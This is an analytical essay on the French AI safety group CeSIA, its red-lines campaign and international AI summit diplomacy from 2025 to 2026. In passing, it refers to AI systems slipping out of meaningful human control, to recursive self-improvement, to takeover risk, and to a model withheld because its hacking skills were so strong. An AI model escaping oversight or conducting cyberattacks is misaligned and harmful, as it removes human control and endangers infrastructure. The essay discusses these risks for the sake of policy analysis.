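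Mark MacCarthy, who teaches at Georgetown University, was blunter in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* (2025). He argued that the press had focused on the supposed triumph of innovation over regulation and missed the real news, that AI safety was no longer the summits' main concern. The familiar argument for welcoming that change, which critics had also made about Bletchley, is that speculative dangers distract governments from present harms.

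One reply is that the risks have become less speculative. Stephen Clare, a co-lead author of the International AI Safety Report, told a panel in February 2026 that many of them, once theoretical, had now been observed, according to Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance* (2026). Cyberattacks, which the governments at Bletchley had singled out, are one example. CeSIA noted in the same newsletter as its verdict on Paris that, by spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found 271 previously unknown vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, and that Anthropic had decided not to release the model publicly because its hacking abilities were so strong.

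The Paris declaration also gives a reason to doubt that catastrophic risk had been crowding out present harms. If it had been, removing it should have left room for firm action on those harms. The declaration includes small steps, such as the platform for public-interest AI, but it places no obligations on developers over bias, disinformation or market power either.

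## What CeSIA concluded about summit advocacy, and what it did next

CeSIA does not seem to have published a list of lessons from the Paris summit. The best evidence of its view of summit advocacy is what its director, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, wrote on internet forums and what the organisation did over the next two years. Segerie states several conclusions explicitly but rarely ties them to Paris, so that link is mostly an inference.

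### What Segerie wrote in spring 2025

Between the summit and mid-April 2025, Segerie posted two relevant comments on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers discuss their work. In one, he argued that the reasons for the forum's traditional aversion to politics no longer applied, and that political progress was "almost necessary for us to be saved". He cited three examples of what policy work could achieve: the EU's AI Act with its code of practice; SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024; and the Seoul summit, where leading developers had promised to publish safety frameworks.

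Paris is missing from the list, although it was the most recent summit and CeSIA had helped prepare it. Segerie presumably did not consider it a success, but he did not say so.

The Seoul example is also weaker than it looks. Segerie based it on a promise that most of the companies had not fully kept, according to the Midas Project, and he did not show that outside advocates had secured that promise.

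He wanted a treaty against developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, which was much more ambitious than anything on a summit agenda. He called it "the only reasonable option". The alternative, as he saw it, was for one company to build a very powerful AI first and use it to stop everyone else. He found that undemocratic and doubted that it was technically possible.

In the other comment, Segerie congratulated Lucie Philippon, who had organised two events, on raising awareness among "around a hundred policymakers". He said such events seemed to be among the most cost-effective ways to change policymakers' minds and wanted many more of them, but he gave no costs and no evidence that anyone had changed their mind. Philippon was also a friend of his and a former CeSIA volunteer, and he had recommended her for the first of the two jobs.

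That first job was a two-day seminar in California in September 2024 for the Pacific Economic Cooperation Council (PECC). PECC's *Responsible Adoption of General-Purpose AI* describes the seminar as an official partner event of the Paris summit. The second job was AI Safety Connect.

### AI Safety Connect

Cyrus Hodes ran AI Safety Connect as a side event during the Paris summit. Philippon writes in *How I switched careers from software engineer to AI policy* (2025) that the organisers had "basically removed safety from the agenda", which made the event the main place in Paris for policymakers and experts to discuss the subject. OpenMined, a non-profit whose director attended, confirms in *Reflections on the 2025 AI Action Summit* that policymakers, researchers and frontier developers were there. But it also describes a session in the main programme where Dario Amodei and Yoshua Bengio discussed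 safe AI development and the EU's code of practice, so safety had not been removed entirely.

The side event became a permanent organisation. It held a second meeting during the UN General Assembly in September 2025 and a third at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, which drew about 250 people, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI Safety Connect summit in Delhi focuses on global cooperation, risks*. Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* records a session two days later at which ministers from Singapore and Malaysia and the head of the OECD discussed priorities for the coming year, including better testing tools and lasting institutions. This was impressive access for a year-old initiative, though its influence is harder to measure.

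### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

On 22 September 2025, CeSIA launched a much larger campaign with The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley. Segerie and The Future Society's Niki Iliadis were the lead organisers.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* is a few paragraphs long. Its signatories warn that AI could soon far surpass human abilities and that many experts expect meaningful human control to become harder in the coming years. They urge governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026.

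The organisers deliberately leave the choice of red lines to scientists and diplomats, but they offer two kinds of examples. Some would restrict what people may do with AI, such as giving it the authority to launch nuclear weapons or using it for mass surveillance. Others would restrict what AI systems themselves may do, and would cover cyberattack agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure if released without controls.

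The agreement would "build upon and enforce" existing frameworks and the companies' voluntary commitments, and hold every advanced developer to shared thresholds. In Seoul, each company had kept the right to set its own thresholds. Segerie explained the minimal approach to The Verge, arguing that if countries could not agree on what they wanted from AI, "they must at least agree on what AI must never do". HOLO's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity* (2025) reproduces his remarks.

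More than 200 prominent people signed at the launch, and the list later passed 300, with over 90 organisations. It includes 15 Nobel or Turing laureates, OpenAI's chief scientist, Anthropic's chief information security officer and several leading Chinese researchers. Z.ai, the Chinese developer formerly known as Zhipu, signed as an organisation. Some signatories had reservations. In *AI red lines*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus explained that he doubted AI would surpass people "soon" but signed because governments had done too little about the risks. The list is weakest on people who can commit a government, as it includes serving members of parliaments but only former presidents and prime ministers.

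The UN General Assembly was a natural place to launch a call for an agreement among states, because every government has a seat there and the Assembly had just created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel on AI. In Paris, by contrast, much had depended on the host. That experience may have influenced CeSIA's choice, but publicity may explain it just as well. Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the call in a speech as the Assembly's high-level week opened.

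The campaign's vocabulary has since become common. Segerie reported that more than 200 of the 1,534 written submissions to the UN dialogue asked for red lines. In September 2026, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, also called for internationally agreed red lines (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). It is hard to know how much of this is due to the campaign.

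In early December 2026, less than four weeks before the deadline for an agreement, governments had not settled on a list of red lines or a way to enforce them.

CeSIA's requests have also become more specific. On 24 September 2026, a year after the launch, the *Statement on RSI 2026*, from CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect, urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which then do the same.

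### CeSIA's verdict on New Delhi

CeSIA criticised the New Delhi summit in far more detail than it is known to have criticised Paris. Governments organised their declaration around seven "chakras", or pillars, including wider access to AI resources and safe, trustworthy AI. CeSIA counted 15 uses of "voluntary" in the text, making it the most frequent word after "AI", and compared the principles to spiritual aspirations. It described voluntary principles in general as "all but designed to be sidestepped or ignored".

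The word count is a weak argument. The Bletchley and Paris declarations were just as voluntary, and repeating the point 15 times does not make a text less binding on governments. The repetition does suggest that the negotiators were anxious to keep anyone from mistaking their text for an obligation.

CeSIA's alternative was a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets nuclear safety standards and carries out inspections. An equivalent for AI would set common red lines and check that countries and companies respected them. CeSIA acknowledged the obvious differences between nuclear facilities and data centres, but thought some verification methods could be adapted. It did not explain how, which is a serious gap because copying a model is far easier than hiding a reactor.

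The newsletter also noted that the heads of the three leading AI companies had recently backed international oversight. Sam Altman of OpenAI had suggested a body like the IAEA, and Amodei an enforceable global treaty that China would sign. CeSIA took this as a sign that industry and scientists agreed that binding rules were needed. But the same newsletter reported that Anthropic, under competitive pressure, had abandoned its promise never to train or deploy a model without sufficient safeguards. Anthropic's reversal is a good argument for binding rules, but also a reason to be cautious about what executives say they would accept.

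CeSIA still went to the summit. It co-organised a workshop, "Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks", at AI Safety Connect's event in New Delhi. The workshop built on the Global Call. CeSIA's Paris invitation had not mentioned red lines.

### How much of this came from Paris

Within eight months, CeSIA moved from a cautious side event in Paris to a campaign for binding prohibitions at the UN. Its launch announcement of December 2024 shows that it already supported red lines before the summit, so the summit cannot have given it the idea. At most, the summit persuaded CeSIA to pursue them on a larger scale and in more places.

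In the summer of 2026, Segerie set out a general theory of advocacy in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*. He based it on two years of meetings with officials rather than on any one summit, and warned readers to discount it because he runs an organisation that does this kind of work.

He argues that good safety measures already exist, but governments do not require them because the people in charge do not believe in the problem. He estimated that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers had never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk, and he thought the same was true of a large majority of the summits' organisers.

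This is only partly convincing as an explanation of Paris. Anne Bouverot, for one, knew the argument about loss of control and rejected it. Segerie conceded that some officials had heard the case and dismissed it. The policy analyst Dean Ball reported after New Delhi that many officials regard talk of human-level AI as slightly discreditable, an American imperialist idea. Segerie replied to this objection by calling for messengers independent of American companies. That is a fair point, though it also serves CeSIA's interests as a French think tank.

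He supported his diagnosis by searching the 1,534 submissions to the UN dialogue. "Cyber" appeared in 518 of them, "superintelligence" in 15 and "takeover" in one. Searching for single words overstates the neglect, and he later added that about 7% of the submissions dealt with loss of control in some form.

Segerie also criticized his allies and CeSIA itself. About ten civil-society groups, most of which had signed the Global Call, named no specific risk in their joint submission to an international consultation because they feared officials would stop reading. CeSIA spent two weeks trying to get the risks included, then declined to sign and sent its own text. But it had also removed the page about risks from its own website to look more institutional, which Segerie now considered a mistake.

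He had become more realistic about events since 2025. He cited research on doorstep campaigning in which ten-minute conversations shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations, and concluded that "single conversations cannot be the plan". If so, the hundred policymakers he had celebrated in 2025 probably did not change their views much. The case for AI Safety Connect then depends on it returning to summit after summit, which it has done.

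### Whether it can work

An agreement to restrain frontier AI needs the countries that build it, and the United States, the most important of them, has refused. Days after the Global Call, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. He repeated the position in New Delhi. A year later, President Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control the technology, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The refusal matters because the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, while China has about 15%, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues,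 2026).

CeSIA replied that an American veto does not stop other countries from moving forward. It pointed to France, which had made a global consensus on AI safety a goal of its G7 presidency, and to Switzerland, which will host the next AI summit in Geneva in 2027 and wants to return to governance.

The French example has since become less convincing. At Évian in June 2026, G7 leaders adopted nine declarations, and their main commitments on AI concerned the protection of children. According to Segerie, the declaration from ministers who met beforehand covered cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear risks, but not loss of control. France also invited the heads of several AI companies to lunch with the leaders, which Tanner and colleagues saw as a continuation of its strategy in Paris.

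Other countries can create institutions without the United States. In July 2026, 29 of them signed an agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization. But Chinese officials present it mainly as a platform for cooperation on innovation, and an international inspectorate could do little without access to American data centres.

Governments change their positions, and it helps to have an agreement ready when they do. In spring 2026 CeSIA suggested that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model might change the Trump administration's mind about regulation. In June Trump signed an order giving the government up to 30 days' access to some frontier models before release. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out compulsory licensing, but it shows that the administration takes some of these risks seriously at home. The administration is still a long way from accepting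 international inspectors.

A different criticism comes from people who share CeSIA's fears. Gabriel Alfour, who devised the strategy of the campaign group ControlAI, thinks AI policy organisations worry too much about respectability. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, argued that most politicians have never heard the case about extinction, rather than that they are resisting it. ControlAI therefore sends them cold emails and tells them directly about extinction risk and the need for binding rules. In little more than a year it briefed over 150 British lawmakers, and 112 supported its campaign.

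CeSIA's cautious invitation to its Sorbonne event is a good example of what Alfour was criticising. Alfour's results are the best evidence here that advocates can speak plainly without losing access. But lawmakers who accept a briefing may already be sympathetic, and supporting a campaign is a much smaller commitment than signing a treaty.

By the summer of 2026 Segerie largely agreed with him. He praised ControlAI's methods and accepted that CeSIA had censored itself. But he still thought that international institutions are less open to pure campaigners, and that CeSIA gets into technical and diplomatic meetings partly because it looks like a serious organisation. He wanted some groups to work from inside and others from outside. This division seems right for summits, where a host can leave a group out of the official programme, though it gives the insiders a permanent reason to soften their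 message.

### Summit diplomacy at the end of 2026

The UN has become a second forum for the subjects that Paris neglected. All 193 member states could take part in the first session of its Global Dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026. CeSIA had addressed more than 1,000 participants at one of the preparatory consultations. Those consultations also exposed a difficulty for safety advocates, because most groups ranked safety first while governments gave that place to help with building their own AI capacity. The General Assembly has so far authorised no sessions after the second, in New York in May 2027.

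The same priority was visible in November 2026 at a Special Summit on AI Safety in Barbados. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, and participants urged support for an initiative to keep frontier models under human control. But according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), the summit closed with a call for more investment in AI capacity in poorer countries. The next day, Guterres told the Security Council that the framework should include common baselines for frontier systems, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). His one-year timetable ends almost a year after the Global Call's deadline.

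Britain, which refused to sign the Paris declaration, now wants an agreement of its own. In *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, the UK Prime Minister's Office (November 2026) announced that Andy Burnham would use the country's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. This is closer to what CeSIA has asked for than anything in the Paris declaration. The United States and China both belong to the G20, so the negotiations would include both powers, but the group works by consensus, so the compact can contain only what both governments accept.
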